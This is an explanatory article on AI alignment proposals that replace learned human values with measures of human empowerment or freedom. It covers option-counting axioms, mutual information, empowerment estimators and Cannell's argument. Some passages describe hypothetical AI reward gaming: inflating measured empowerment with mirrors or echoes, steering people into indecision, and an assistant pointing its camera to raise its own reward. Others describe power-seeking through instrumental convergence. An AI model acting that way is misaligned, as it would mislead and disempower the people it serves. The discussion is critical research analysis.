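# Freedom and Empowerment as Stand-Ins for Human Values

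## What does it mean to use freedom in place of values?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as people would want them to. In most proposals, the system learns what people value by asking them, watching them or training on their judgements, and then pursues it. In a smaller group of proposals, the system skips this step and tries to increase people's freedom instead, meaning their ability to act on whatever goals they turn out to have or, in one version, how free they feel. "Values" here means what a person cares about for its own sake, whether or not they can state it. An "assistant" is an AI system that acts on a person's behalf.

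Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) illustrate the difference in *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment") with a person who wants to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry the person, or it could move the objects aside and let the person walk.

To carry someone, the robot has to choose a destination. If several rooms open off the hallway and the robot guesses wrong, the person ends up in the wrong room, having had no part in the choice. The robot can clear the floor without guessing, because a clear floor helps the person reach any of the rooms. But walking may be slower than being carried, and a clear floor doesn't help someone who cannot walk. Du and colleagues say that the better choice depends on context, and that there is no clear line between helping a person with a task and doing it for them.

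The robot that clears the floor must still know that the person can walk but cannot lift the objects. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) state that their version assumes both a model of how people behave once they have a given goal and an understanding of how the world responds to what people and machines do. The proposal therefore replaces knowledge of what a person wants with knowledge of what the person can do, and it is attractive only to the extent that the second is easier to get.

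### Why values are hard to specify

In the forum post *Freedom Is All We Need* (2023), Leo Glisic doubts that we can learn people's values by asking them, because people know themselves incompletely, their values depend on context, and few if any could write out a complete list. He cites no evidence, but it is easy to try listing your own values. Someone who lists honesty, family and health may not remember how much they value being left alone on a Sunday morning until a phone call interrupts it.

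A complete list of human values would also contain conflicts. One reader who replied to Glisic imagined a person who badly wants something on Monday, gets it, and on Tuesday badly wants to be rid of its consequences. An assistant that helped on Monday would have helped cause the problem. Conflicts between people are wider. The paper *Position* (2026) points out that developers can already train an AI to share the values of a Silicon Valley techno-optimist, a degrowth environmentalist or a devout religious traditionalist, and it argues that the sum of everyone's preferences is the wrong target. It shares the view that values are a difficult target, but instead of freedom it proposes a fixed minimum of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with room for disagreement above that.

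People's values also change. In the forum post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell worries about a powerful system that gets a person's present values right and then holds the world to them. He thinks the values most particular to us now are the ones most likely to drift, so fixing them in place ("lock-in") could be disastrous even if the system had read them accurately.

The remaining option is to infer what people want from what they do. If a hallway ends in two doors side by side, an observer can't tell which one a person is heading for until nearly the last step. More watching would settle that case, but not every case. A man who keeps losing at chess to his daughter may want her to win, or he may be bad at chess, and the moves are the same either way. To infer his wishes from his play, an observer must first assume something about his skill. Du and colleagues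 write that this kind of inference goes wrong in practice when people do not act in the roughly rational way the assistant's model assumes, or when the assistant's list of candidate goals omits the real one. Heitzig and Potham go further and cite earlier work for the claim that human goals are "non-identifiable", meaning that several different goals can fit the evidence equally well however much of it there is. They contrast their approach with assistance games, in which the assistant is uncertain about the person's reward and learns about it through interaction.

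How much it matters whether freedom can replace values depends on how precisely an AI's goals must be specified. According to *The Technology of Liberalism*, an essay on the same debates, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, and his followers think a sufficiently capable AI will pursue its goals so thoroughly that its makers must encode exactly the right ones. On this view, making an AI smart is easier than giving it the right goals, because false beliefs get corrected when predictions fail, and nothing comparable corrects a wrong goal. People who accept this have a strong reason to look for a goal that takes less detail to specify, but that reason is much weaker for those who expect AI systems to do tolerably well with a rough sketch of human values.

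### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Freedom used in place of values is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises instead of what matters. Under Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure that tracks its target well tends to stop doing so once somebody optimises hard for it.

A cook who wants to make good tacos might judge them by customers' comments. As long as the cook makes only modest efforts, better tacos and better comments go together. But a cook who cares only about the comments will eventually notice that flattery improves them with less effort than fresh tortillas do. Glisic uses tacos to state a condition on any objective for a powerful AI: persuading someone that a mediocre taco was great should take more effort than making a great one.

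The law holds because people pick a proxy that has tracked the target only over the range of things people ordinarily do. A system that searches widely enough leaves that range and can find actions that raise the proxy but leave the target unchanged, or even wreck it. In an example from the forum discussion *Alignment and Freedom*, a superintelligent traffic controller bulldozes car-free neighbourhoods because they stand in the way of a 5% improvement in the city's traffic flow. A controller that could only adjust the lights could not have done this.

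An assistant that learns values from behaviour has this problem too. It optimises a proxy, its own estimate of those values, and that estimate can diverge from the actual values under strong optimisation. It is useful to compare proxies by how closely they follow what people care about in ordinary conditions and how badly they fail when a capable system optimises them.

### Three things people mean by freedom

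Writers on this topic use "freedom" for quite different quantities: what a person can do, what a person can do that they care about, and felt freedom, which is how free the person feels or says they feel. An argument about one does not automatically apply to another.

Freedom here depends on how many different outcomes a person can bring about, rather than on how many options are open to them. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing of a robot that operates four doors around a person. One door is too small for the person to get through, and another leads to the same place as its neighbour, so opening all four lets the person reach no more places than opening the other two. Philosophers have studied a related idea, "option-freedom", without reference to AI. In *The Freedom of Future People*, Schmidt traces its use for future generations back to a 1998 argument that sustainable development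 should keep those generations' sets of options diverse.

Two outcomes can differ in ways that matter to no one. The forum post *Defining Freedom* compares the choice of whether to go to a ball with the choice of whether to wear white or black socks there. Each choice has two distinct outcomes, so counting outcomes gives both choices the same value, but only the choice about whether to go seems worth much. The post advises relying on intuition at this point, which is reasonable for a human reader but not much help to a machine.

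How free people feel also differs from what they can do. Glisic does not feel restricted by being unable to levitate, since levitation is impossible. Being forbidden to rob his neighbour does not make him feel less free either, because he has no wish to do it.

Felt freedom doesn't always match a person's ability to do what they care about. Glisic conjectures that people feel free when they are able to exercise their values, but he also raises the case of a drug or brain implant that makes someone feel freer without making the things they care about any easier to attain. Conversely, a student who could win a scholarship she would care about a great deal feels no freer if she has never heard of it.

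Most people would probably want an assistant to increase their ability to do the things they care about. Measuring that directly requires knowing what they care about, which is the difficulty this approach is meant to avoid, so the proposals measure it indirectly. The formal measures count what a person can do, on the assumption that enough of it matters to that person. Glisic's proposal is to ask people how free they feel, which relies on their answers being honest and well informed.

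### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The formal proposals take most of their terms from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which behaviour earns a high score. The hallway example is enough to introduce those terms.

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, which here means the positions of the person, the robot and each box. An *action* is a move someone can make in that state, such as taking a step or pushing a box. The action leads to a new state, possibly with some randomness. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in every state. A *reward* is a number the system receives that measures how good a state is, and the system looks for the policy with the highest total reward.

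*Discounting* gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones. The system multiplies a reward that arrives *t* steps from now by γ^t, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, so that the total it tries to maximise is

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

A reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value when γ is 0.9, and about 90% when γ is 0.99.

The *planning horizon* is how far ahead a system or a measure looks. A fixed horizon ignores outcomes beyond it, whereas discounting gives later outcomes less weight. Suppose the nearest box is five steps from the person, and the robot counts the places the person could reach within three steps. Moving the box wouldn't change the count, so the robot has no reason to do it. If the robot counts places within ten steps instead, the box can affect the count. The designer's choice of horizon can therefore determine whether the robot helps.

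In Du and colleagues' model of assistance, the person has a goal that the robot cannot observe. The robot also has no access to the person's policy, so it treats the person's actions as part of how the world changes. Its reward combines a term for ordinary requirements, such as avoiding collisions, with an estimate of the person's *empowerment* multiplied by a coefficient. Empowerment is roughly the most information that the person's actions could carry into the later state of the world. The coefficient sets how much weight this proxy gets relative to the ordinary requirements. Heitzig and Potham use no outside reward. They define a goal as a set of states in which the person would count it as attained, and build the robot's objective from the many goals a person might have.

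These terms also allow a short proof that a person's behaviour is not enough to determine their values. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so behaviour alone cannot show how strongly a person cares. If every reward is zero, all policies are equally good, so anything a person does is consistent with their caring about nothing.

### A short chronology

- 2005: Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, define the measure for a single agent, because designers otherwise have to devise and adjust a new utility function for every task.
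- 2017: Salge and Polani, whom Heitzig and Potham cite as forerunners, explore giving an AI system the task of empowering a human user.
- 2020: Du and colleagues turn the idea into a training method for assistants and try it with human users.
- 2022: Cannell argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that a safe AI has no need of a detailed model of our values and should simply empower us.
- 2023: Glisic proposes that advanced AI systems should optimise how free every human feels, subject to weightings and restrictions.
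- 2024: *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes an algorithm for empowering people in larger and more complicated environments.
- August 2025: *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) replaces the information measure with one that rests on a person's ability to attain many possible goals.
- October 2025: *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) carries the approach over to language models, with an assistant that writes the predictable text and leaves the design decisions to the person.
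- November 2025: *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) takes up the bystander, a person whom an assistant affects while it serves someone else.
- August 2026: Heitzig and Potham derive an objective for whole populations from a list of stated conditions, among them an aversion to unequal power.

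## How can a person's ability to act be measured?

The simplest way to measure what a person can do is to count their options. Economists have studied this method closely, partly because their standard theory gave unused options no weight. Sen (1987) explains in *Freedom of Choice* that, in consumer theory, the value of the set of things a person can afford depends only on the item they pick. If every other item vanished from the shops, the person would count as no worse off. Sen points out that even if this were right about the person's well-being, it wouldn't show that they were just as free. A measure of freedom has to take account of the options the person didn't choose.

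### Counting options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990) asked how to rank menus by the freedom they offer, where a menu is the set of options open to someone. They proposed three axioms, which Foster (2010) restates in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*:

- *Anonymity.* All menus with exactly one option offer the same freedom, whatever that option is.
- *Strict monotonicity.* A menu of two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of those two.
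- *Independence.* Adding the same new option to two menus leaves their ranking unchanged, and so does removing an option that they share.

The ranking must also be transitive, meaning that if menu A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. The theorem is that only one ranking meets all these conditions. In that ranking, A offers at least as much freedom as B exactly when |A| ≥ |B|, where |A| is the number of options on menu A. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this rule a "naive principle".

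An example with four drinks shows why the axioms rank menus by size alone. Anonymity makes {tea} tie with {juice}. Independence lets us add coffee to both, so {tea, coffee} ties with {juice, coffee}. Anonymity also makes {coffee} tie with {milk}, and adding juice to both makes {juice, coffee} tie with {juice, milk}. So {tea, coffee} ties with {juice, milk}, although the two menus have no drinks in common. Swapping one drink at a time in this way shows that any two menus of the same size tie. Strict monotonicity puts {tea, coffee} above {tea}. Adding the same drinks to both, together with the ties between menus of equal size, puts every menu above any menu with one drink fewer, so a larger menu always ranks higher.

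Foster loosens the axioms to find out which one produces the result. If an extra option can leave freedom unchanged but never reduce it, one other ranking becomes possible, in which all menus tie. If he also drops the part of independence about removing options, he gets rankings that count options up to some limit and ignore the rest, so ten options might offer as much freedom as a thousand. None of these rankings depends on what the options are, and Foster concludes that anonymity is the key axiom. He reads the theorem as describing the ranking that remains when we know nothing that distinguishes one option from another. He thinks that if we do know the person's preferences, defenders of anonymity should explain why we should ignore those preferences.

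### Does it matter how good the options are?

Amartya Sen objects to measuring freedom by counting options because freedom depends on how good the options are. Someone choosing among three dangerous, badly paid jobs has as many options as someone choosing among three jobs they would love, but it seems wrong to call them equally free. Sen calls the freedoms that matter "capabilities" and defines them as real opportunities to be and do things that people value and have reason to value.

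One response is to rank menus by their best option. Foster shows that this works if the person has a single known preference ordering, but it brings back the indifference to unused options that Sen criticised in consumer theory. Foster also considers a person who may turn out to have any of several preference orderings. One menu then offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every one of those orderings. Foster builds a count on this comparison, and it gives the same ranking as simply counting options when every possible ordering is included. Complete ignorance about preferences is therefore one justification for counting options. Turner and colleagues start from a similar idea in their measure POWER, which averages how well an agent could do across many possible reward functions.

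The philosopher Ian Carter defends measuring freedom without regard to the worth of the options. In *Grounding Equal Freedom*, an interview with Costella (2021), he distinguishes the specific value of being free to do a particular thing from the non-specific value of freedom as such. He argues that if we score a set of options by how good each one is, we are measuring those other goods, and the word "freedom" adds nothing. If freedom is also valuable as such, we need to know how much of it a person has, and that quantity cannot depend on what the options are worth. Carter accepts that both kinds of value matter. His reply to Sen therefore shows that a value-free measure has something to measure, but an assistant that maximised only this measure would leave out the specific value of the options it made possible.

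Carter (2004), in *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice*, suggests that some of the problems with Pattanaik and Xu's axioms come from conflating freedom with freedom of choice. A person can have freedom without freedom of choice, and can gain either one without gaining the other. For example, someone who can do only one thing is free to do it but has nothing to choose between.

Even if freedom has non-specific value, counting options may be the wrong way to measure it. Garnett (2015), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, considers whether variety matters instead. Someone who can travel by blue car or train seems freer than someone who can travel by blue car or red car. We may value spare options partly because we could be wrong about which option is best, and if we are wrong about blue cars, a train is a better backup than a red car. Garnett also imagines two fridges,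 one with fifty identical cans of Coke and one with five hundred. Hardly anyone would care which fridge they chose from. He still defends a pure count as one component of a neutral measure, alongside judgements about what particular freedoms are worth.

### Mutual information

Counting options also assumes that people control the results of their choices. Suppose a panel has two buttons, one for each of two lifts. If the wiring is so bad that each button calls a lift at random, the person still has two buttons but can't control which lift comes. A useful measure should fall as the wiring gets worse.

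Mutual information has this property. It is the number of bits that knowing one quantity tells you, on average, about another. For an action X and an outcome Y, the formula is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x) p(y|x) log₂ [ p(y|x) / p(y) ]

where the sum runs over every pair of an action and an outcome. Here p(x) is the probability that the person takes action x, p(y|x) is the probability of outcome y after that action, and p(y) is the probability of y overall. The fraction in brackets shows how much more likely the action makes the outcome. If the action makes no difference, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

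Suppose a person picks each of four doors equally often, and every door reliably leads to a different room. Each room has a probability of ¼ overall and 1 once we know the person picked its door. Dividing 1 by ¼ gives 4, and log₂ 4 is 2 bits. Eight reliable doors give 3 bits. Each doubling of the number of reliable outcomes adds one bit.

Now suppose that each lift button calls the wrong lift 10% of the time and the person presses the two equally often. Nine times in ten the right lift comes, the fraction is 0.9/0.5, and its logarithm is about 0.85. One time in ten the wrong lift comes, the fraction is 0.1/0.5, and the logarithm is about −2.32. The average is

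0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 ≈ 0.53 bits

Perfect wiring would give 1 bit, so a 10% failure rate removes almost half. Most people would judge a button that works nine times out of ten less harshly. Heitzig and Potham's goal-attainment power avoids this because it is based on how reliably a person could attain each goal.

The mutual information also doesn't depend on whether the buttons do what their labels suggest. If each button always calls the other lift, it is still a full bit, as it is with perfect wiring. This is right for a person who knows the wires are swapped, but it overstates the control of a visitor who believes the labels.

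### Empowerment

Mutual information depends partly on the person's habits, because the formula includes how often they take each action. To measure what the person could do, we have to remove that dependence. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, do so by taking the largest value that mutual information can reach under any pattern of actions:

E = max over p(a) of I(A;S′)

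Here *A* is a sequence of *n* actions and *S′* is what the agent's sensor registers after the last of them. Engineers call such a maximum a channel capacity. For a noisy telephone line, it is the most information the line can carry, however the sender encodes the message. In empowerment, the agent is the sender, its actions are the message, and the world is the line. Du and colleagues use the same formula but take *S′* to be a state of the world, an important difference for assistants.

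Suppose a panel has three buttons, two of which open the same door, while the third opens another. A person who presses all three equally often conveys about 0.92 bits, because one door opens twice as often as the other. Opening each door half the time conveys 1 bit, which is the maximum. Empowerment is defined by this maximum, so the duplicate button adds nothing to it, although it adds one to a count of options. If a hundred actions all have the same result, empowerment is zero.

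Du and colleagues note that the formula fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance, so the person can't react along the way. This understates what people can do in a noisy world. Someone crossing an icy car park corrects each slip as it happens and usually reaches the right car, but might end up almost anywhere if they had to plan every step before setting out. Other researchers have developed versions of the formula that allow for feedback.

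When each action has only one possible result, empowerment depends only on the number of outcomes a person can reach. Empowerment is the maximum mutual information between actions and outcomes, and mutual information is the uncertainty about the outcome minus the uncertainty that remains once we know the action. Here, knowing the action leaves no uncertainty, so mutual information equals the uncertainty about the outcome. With N possible outcomes, that uncertainty is greatest when all are equally likely, which gives an empowerment of log₂ N bits.

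Klyubin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on an endless grid of squares that can step in four directions or stay put. In *n* steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, for one step and log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits, for five. An immovable box nearby puts a few cells out of reach and lowers five-step empowerment to as little as 5.86 bits. In a maze, one-step empowerment ranges from 1 bit in a dead end, where the agent can only stay or go back, to 2.32 bits in a cell open on all sides. Ten-step empowerment tends to be higher in cells from which the agent can reach the rest of the maze in few steps. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a general measure, and this one needs no special rules for boxes or dead ends.

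But Sen's objection to counting applies here too. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes a person can reach, so it ranks situations in the same order as a count would. Four terrible jobs and four excellent ones both provide 2 bits. Carter's reply also applies, with the same limit. Even if empowerment measures how much a person can do, it doesn't measure how much of that is worth doing.

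The problem of variety can also become worse. If we record which can a person takes from Garnett's fridge, empowerment is about 5.6 bits with fifty cans and about 9.0 bits with five hundred, a gain of about 3.3 bits. A person with only one possible career would gain 3 bits from having eight reliable ones to choose from. An assistant that chose between these improvements by empowerment alone would therefore provide the bigger fridge rather than the extra careers.

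### Effective empowerment and reachability

To compute the maximum in the formula, we would need to know what happens under patterns of behaviour that the person may never show. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* avoids this by dropping the maximisation. Its measure, effective empowerment, is the mutual information between a person's current action and a later state when the person and the assistant behave as they actually do. Added up over time with discounting, it is

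E(π_H, π_R) = expected value of Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

where π_H and π_R are the policies of the human and the robot, aₜ is the person's action at step *t*, sₜ is the state at that step, and s⁺ is a state at some randomly chosen later time. Nearer times are more likely. With γ at 0.9, the later state is ten steps away on average.

The paper gives two reasons to prefer effective empowerment. The practical reason is that the assistant can observe only the person's current behaviour and has no samples from a more capable person. The other is that a person's behaviour carries some information about what is useful to them. Unlike ordinary empowerment, effective empowerment does not rise when the assistant adds an option the person never uses.

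The weakness of effective empowerment is clearest in a person who always does the same thing. Suppose someone takes the kitchen door every morning, though all four reliable doors are open to them. Their empowerment is 2 bits, but their effective empowerment is zero, because mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty about the action, and we already know which door they will take. Effective empowerment would still be zero if the assistant bricked up the other three doors, and even blocking the kitchen door wouldn't reduce it.

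Like a person who acts out of habit, a decisive person who takes the single best action in every state scores zero everywhere, whereas someone who can't decide between doors scores well. An assistant that maximises the measure might therefore steer people towards situations in which they are undecided.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* deals with this through the assumptions of its main theorem, which relates effective empowerment to how well the person does by their own lights. It assumes that the person is "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that they choose better actions more often but not always. A number β sets how consistent they are. It also assumes that their possible rewards are spread evenly over all the states, so that across the range of goals they try to reach every part of the world. The spread of rewards can represent uncertainty about one person's aims, a set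 of skills the person might use, or a population of people with different aims. Given a long enough horizon, and provided that every state is reachable, the theorem is

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

where J is the person's average reward across those goals and e is about 2.718.

A person who always has the same goal does not fit the assumption of evenly spread rewards, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them. A given amount of effective empowerment also guarantees less as people become more consistent, because a larger β makes the right-hand side larger for the same reward. In practice, an assistant might learn from many people, or from one person on days with different errands, and the actions in its data would then vary even if each person were decisive. But the assistant would be measuring variation across people and occasions, not what a particular person could do now.

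State reachability, which some researchers call "choice", avoids the problem of habit. It is the number of distinct states a person can reach within the planning horizon. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of this number. In a noisy world the two differ, because a state can be reachable even if the person can't control whether they reach it. If a person's only button sends them to a random room, every room is reachable, but empowerment is zero. The following table compares the measures in three cases, with effective empowerment calculated for a single choice.

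| Measure | Four reliable doors, all used equally | Four reliable doors, person always takes the first | One button that leads to one of four rooms at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| State reachability | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Effective empowerment | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

### Estimating empowerment

A computer can calculate empowerment exactly for a small problem. The standard method, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, needs a table of how likely each action sequence is to lead to each state. It starts by guessing a probability of using each sequence, raises the probabilities of the sequences whose outcomes differ most from the average, and repeats until the probabilities stop changing.

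The table soon becomes too big. An agent with five actions has 3,125 possible sequences over five steps, almost 10 million over ten, and about 95 trillion over twenty. On an empty grid, those 95 trillion sequences end in only 841 cells, and we could get the answer from the formula without a table. But a room full of movable objects has no such formula, and each added object multiplies the number of possible states, so designers who want an assistant to look far ahead have to estimate the answer.

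In their grid experiments, Du and colleagues estimate a person's ability to act by simulating 1,000 random action sequences, counting the distinct final arrangements of person and blocks, and taking the logarithm. A thousand samples can yield at most a thousand arrangements, so the estimate cannot exceed about 10 bits. Random steps also tend to cancel out. Someone who wanders at random for twenty steps usually ends up close to where they started, so the sample may not include distant places they could easily reach on purpose.

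In a continuous world, where positions can differ by any amount, almost every simulated ending is distinct, so counting distinct endings is uninformative. Du and colleagues instead use the variance of the final states, a measure of how widely they spread. It can be computed quickly enough to use while a real person is operating the system. On a simulated pendulum, it reproduces the main features of the known empowerment values, with the highest value when the pendulum is upright. They state that it relies on the noise being small and similar everywhere. Large noise also spreads out the final states, so the variance would overstate how much control the person has.

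Variance and empowerment can also rank situations differently when there is no noise. Suppose a person can reliably reach two rooms, one at each end of a corridor ten metres long. If both rooms are equally likely, the variance of the person's final position is 25. If the person can instead reach eleven equally likely rooms, one at every metre from 0 to 10, the variance falls to 10, but empowerment rises from 1 bit to about 3.5. An assistant that used variance would prefer the corridor with two rooms.

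**Variational estimates.** Another approach is to train a model to guess from the final state which actions led there. If the guesses are good, the actions must have left a recognisable mark on the world. The estimate is

H(A) + average of log₂ q(a|s′)

where H(A) is the uncertainty about the actions before we see the result, and q(a|s′) is the probability that the model gives to the actual actions after seeing final state s′. For any given pattern of actions this can't exceed the true mutual information, so it is a lower bound. With the lift buttons that fail 10% of the time, a model that assigns the right probabilities reaches the true value of 0.53 bits, while one that always answers fifty-fifty gives zero. A low estimate can therefore mean either that the person has little control or that the model is bad at guessing. Du and colleagues judged the existing methods of this kind too slow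 for training with people in the loop.

**Contrastive estimates.** *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* trains a model to tell real futures from mismatched ones. The model receives a state, the actions that the person and the assistant took, and a collection of later states, only one of which actually followed. To pick out the right one, it learns a score that reflects how much more likely that future is after those actions than in general. A companion model does the same without seeing the person's action. Subtracting its score from the first one leaves, up to a constant,

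log [ P(future | state, person's action) / P(future | state) ]

which is the logarithm of the fraction in the definition of mutual information. The assistant receives this difference as its reward and learns to increase the total over time.

The method needs neither a simulator nor a table of states, so designers can use it with images. But because it learns from what people do, it estimates effective empowerment rather than the maximum. It also requires the assistant to observe the person's actions, which the paper lists as a limitation. Goodhart's law applies to all three kinds of estimate. An assistant that optimises hard may find situations in which the estimate is high only because it is wrong.

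### How the description of the world changes the answer

Even with unlimited computing power, someone has to decide which differences between outcomes count. Suppose a person can go to any of four destinations and set a lamp to any of sixteen colours. If the description of the world includes both, there are 4 × 16 = 64 distinct outcomes and the person has 6 bits of empowerment, 2 from the destinations and 4 from the lamp. If the assistant can provide either the lamp or access to the destinations, providing the lamp adds twice as much empowerment.

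For the same person in the same room, the lamp's colour adds no bits if the designer leaves it out of the description. If the designer distinguishes 256 shades instead of 16, the colour adds 8 bits instead of 4, four times as much as the destinations.

Klyubin and colleagues published an example of the same effect in their grid experiments. Without a box, the agent can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its five-step empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of 61, or 5.93 bits. Adding a box that the agent can push raises empowerment near the box to as much as 7.79 bits, which corresponds to about 221 combinations of positions, because the agent can now end up in the same cell with the box in different places. The increase appears only if the agent's sensor reports where the box is. If the sensor reports only the agent's own position, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box.

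Philosophers met this difficulty when they tried to count options. Garnett discusses Robert Sugden's objection that we can't divide what a person can do into separate, countable options without relying on some view of what matters. For example, a walk to the shop could count as one option or as two, one for each side of the street. In the interview with Costella, Carter accepts that the choice of a metric may rest on ethical reasons. He claims only that the metric itself should contain no ethical terms. A measure can be value-free in that sense even if its designer relied on values to choose what to count.

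An assistant's designer makes a value judgement when choosing what to include in the description of a state, but doesn't need a full account of what the person wants. A designer who leaves out the lamp must believe that places matter more than lamp colours, but needn't know which place the person wants to go to. Other choices are harder. If the person works in lighting, they might care a great deal about the sixteen colours, and a fixed description that suits most people would leave out what they care about most. The designer could instead give outcomes different weights, which makes the measure more sensible but requires knowing more about the person's values.

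### Mirrors, echoes and unnoticed effects

Klyubin and colleagues measure empowerment at the agent's own sensor to capture the control that an agent both has and can perceive. A change that the agent can't detect therefore adds nothing to its empowerment. This measure has a clear advantage for a robot on its own, which can work out its empowerment from its own actions and sensor readings without anyone supplying a description of the outside world.

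An assistant that tries to increase this quantity for someone else can raise the score by feeding the person's actions back to their senses, without giving them any more influence over the world. Suppose a person can make 32 distinguishable facial expressions. People can't normally see their own faces, so these expressions barely affect what reaches their eyes. If the assistant puts a mirror in front of the person, each expression produces a different image. The mirror can add as many as 5 bits to the score, while a choice of four reliable doors adds 2.

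Echoes can also raise a person's measured empowerment. Suppose a person claps or stays silent in each of ten short intervals, and we measure what they hear in the few seconds after the last one. In an open field, they hear silence whatever they did. In a canyon, they might hear the whole pattern come back, and the 1,024 possible patterns carry 10 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment measured at the person's senses would have good reason to move them to the canyon, or to sit them in front of a screen that repeated everything they did.

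Mirrors and echoes can be useful. People shave with mirrors, and a diary also returns what its owner put into it. The objection is that the measure can't distinguish feedback people can use from feedback they only perceive.

Measuring effects on states removes this incentive, because the mirror then adds no empowerment. If the state includes the person's facial expression, the 5 bits are counted with or without a mirror, since the reflection depends entirely on the face. If the state leaves out both the face and its reflection, the expressions aren't counted at all. Du and colleagues and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* both measure effects on states.

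This has a drawback, because a state can include changes that the person never notices. Suppose a keypad in someone's kitchen sets a counter in a locked basement to any number from 0 to 999. If the counter is part of the state, the keypad gives its owner almost 10 bits of empowerment, even if they don't know the counter exists. A sensor-based measure would rightly assign the keypad zero bits. A designer could count only changes in the state that the person can perceive, but would then have to model what the person notices as well as what they can do.

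The assistant also has to use its own sensors to find out what state the world is in. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* assumes that the person and the assistant share the same state, and warns that an assistant that can restrict the information in its own observations might do so to raise its reward. For example, it could point its camera at the parts of the room where the person's actions have the most visible effects. Its estimate of the person's empowerment would then go up, even though the person could do no more than before.

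## Why would more options serve values the AI does not know?

Even an assistant that measures a person's options perfectly needs a reason to think that more of them would be good for that person. Cannell's reason, in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, is instrumental convergence, the claim that the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and keeping options open, serve most final goals. Someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to own a racehorse both do better with money, good health and influential friends. An assistant that doesn't know which of these goals a person has can still help by providing these things.

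AI safety researchers usually treat instrumental convergence as a danger, because it gives an AI with almost any goal a reason to gain power over people. Cannell agrees that it is dangerous, but proposes building AI to seek power on people's behalf.

### Cannell's argument

Cannell argues that anyone who accepts the first three of these claims has to accept the fourth:

1. Instrumental convergence holds in realistic environments, so agents with almost any long-term goal do well to seek empowerment.
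2. An approximate drive for empowerment is useful in an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's.
3. An AGI will learn a model of the world that includes itself and other agents.
4. An AGI that serves people differs from one that serves itself only in whose empowerment it maximises.

He thinks the first claim is intuitively obvious and that it largely implies the second. He also points to experiments in which artificial agents whose only goal was their own empowerment learned to use keys, escape predators and open doors. He concedes that their worlds were simple and that the agents often already knew how those worlds worked. A newly built AGI would have to explore first, so he counts curiosity as part of the drive.

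For the third claim, he argues that an intelligent system must predict its own future behaviour and can use much of the same machinery to predict other agents. A chess player does this when they predict an opponent's next move by imagining what they would play in that position.

The fourth claim depends on how such a system would plan. A selfish AGI predicts how the future would go under each plan, finds itself in each prediction, estimates how much power it would have, and chooses the plan with the highest estimate. To make an AGI that serves people, designers would keep this procedure but have the system find people in the predictions and estimate their power instead. Cannell compares this to the golden rule, since the AGI does for a person what it would want done for itself if it were in their place and planning for the long term.

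One reader objected that the first three claims could be true and the fourth false. The two systems differ in at least one more way, because designers have to specify which parts of a predicted future count as the person. This gets difficult if the person changes a lot, such as by moving their mind onto a computer, as Cannell hopes people will. Cannell agrees that identifying the right agent is much of the challenge, but thinks a selfish AGI would have the same problem keeping track of itself.

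In the comments on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubted that an AGI would learn a usable concept of empowerment by itself. He has such a concept but no idea how someone should spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle as much as possible. He would rather write down a formula and teach it to the system with many worked examples. Cannell replied that he never meant the AGI to learn the concept, because empowerment would be its built-in objective. Designers would then have to choose a formula, and each available formula goes wrong in some cases.

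Cannell also claims that nearly every technical objection to an AGI that empowers people applies equally to one that empowers itself. This is plausible for engineering problems, such as estimating empowerment in a complicated world, but it doesn't show whether the people benefit. A person who gains power but loses the one thing they wanted is worse off. That objection doesn't apply to a selfish AGI, which is still powerful even if it never uses its power well.

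### Does patience make everyone's plans the same?

Cannell's boldest claim is that, as discounting vanishes, plans that are good for power and plans that are good for almost any values coincide. In the notation used so far, his formula is roughly

lim (γ → 1) of f(Σ γᵗ P(wₜ)) ≈ f(Σ γᵗ V(wₜ))

where wₜ is the state of the world at time *t*, P measures the person's power in that state, V is how good the state is by the person's own values, and *f* picks the plan with the highest total. An assistant can compute the left-hand side without knowing V.

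Saving money shows why this might be true. Suppose someone can spend £100 today or invest it and have £300 next year, and that spending three times as much is worth three times as much to them. Investing is then better for anyone whose yearly discount factor γ is above one third, because 3γ is greater than 1, whether they are saving for malaria research or a racehorse. But this doesn't apply to someone who needs the £100 for a train ticket to see their dying father. It also doesn't determine when to stop investing, and a planner that never discounted might never spend the money.

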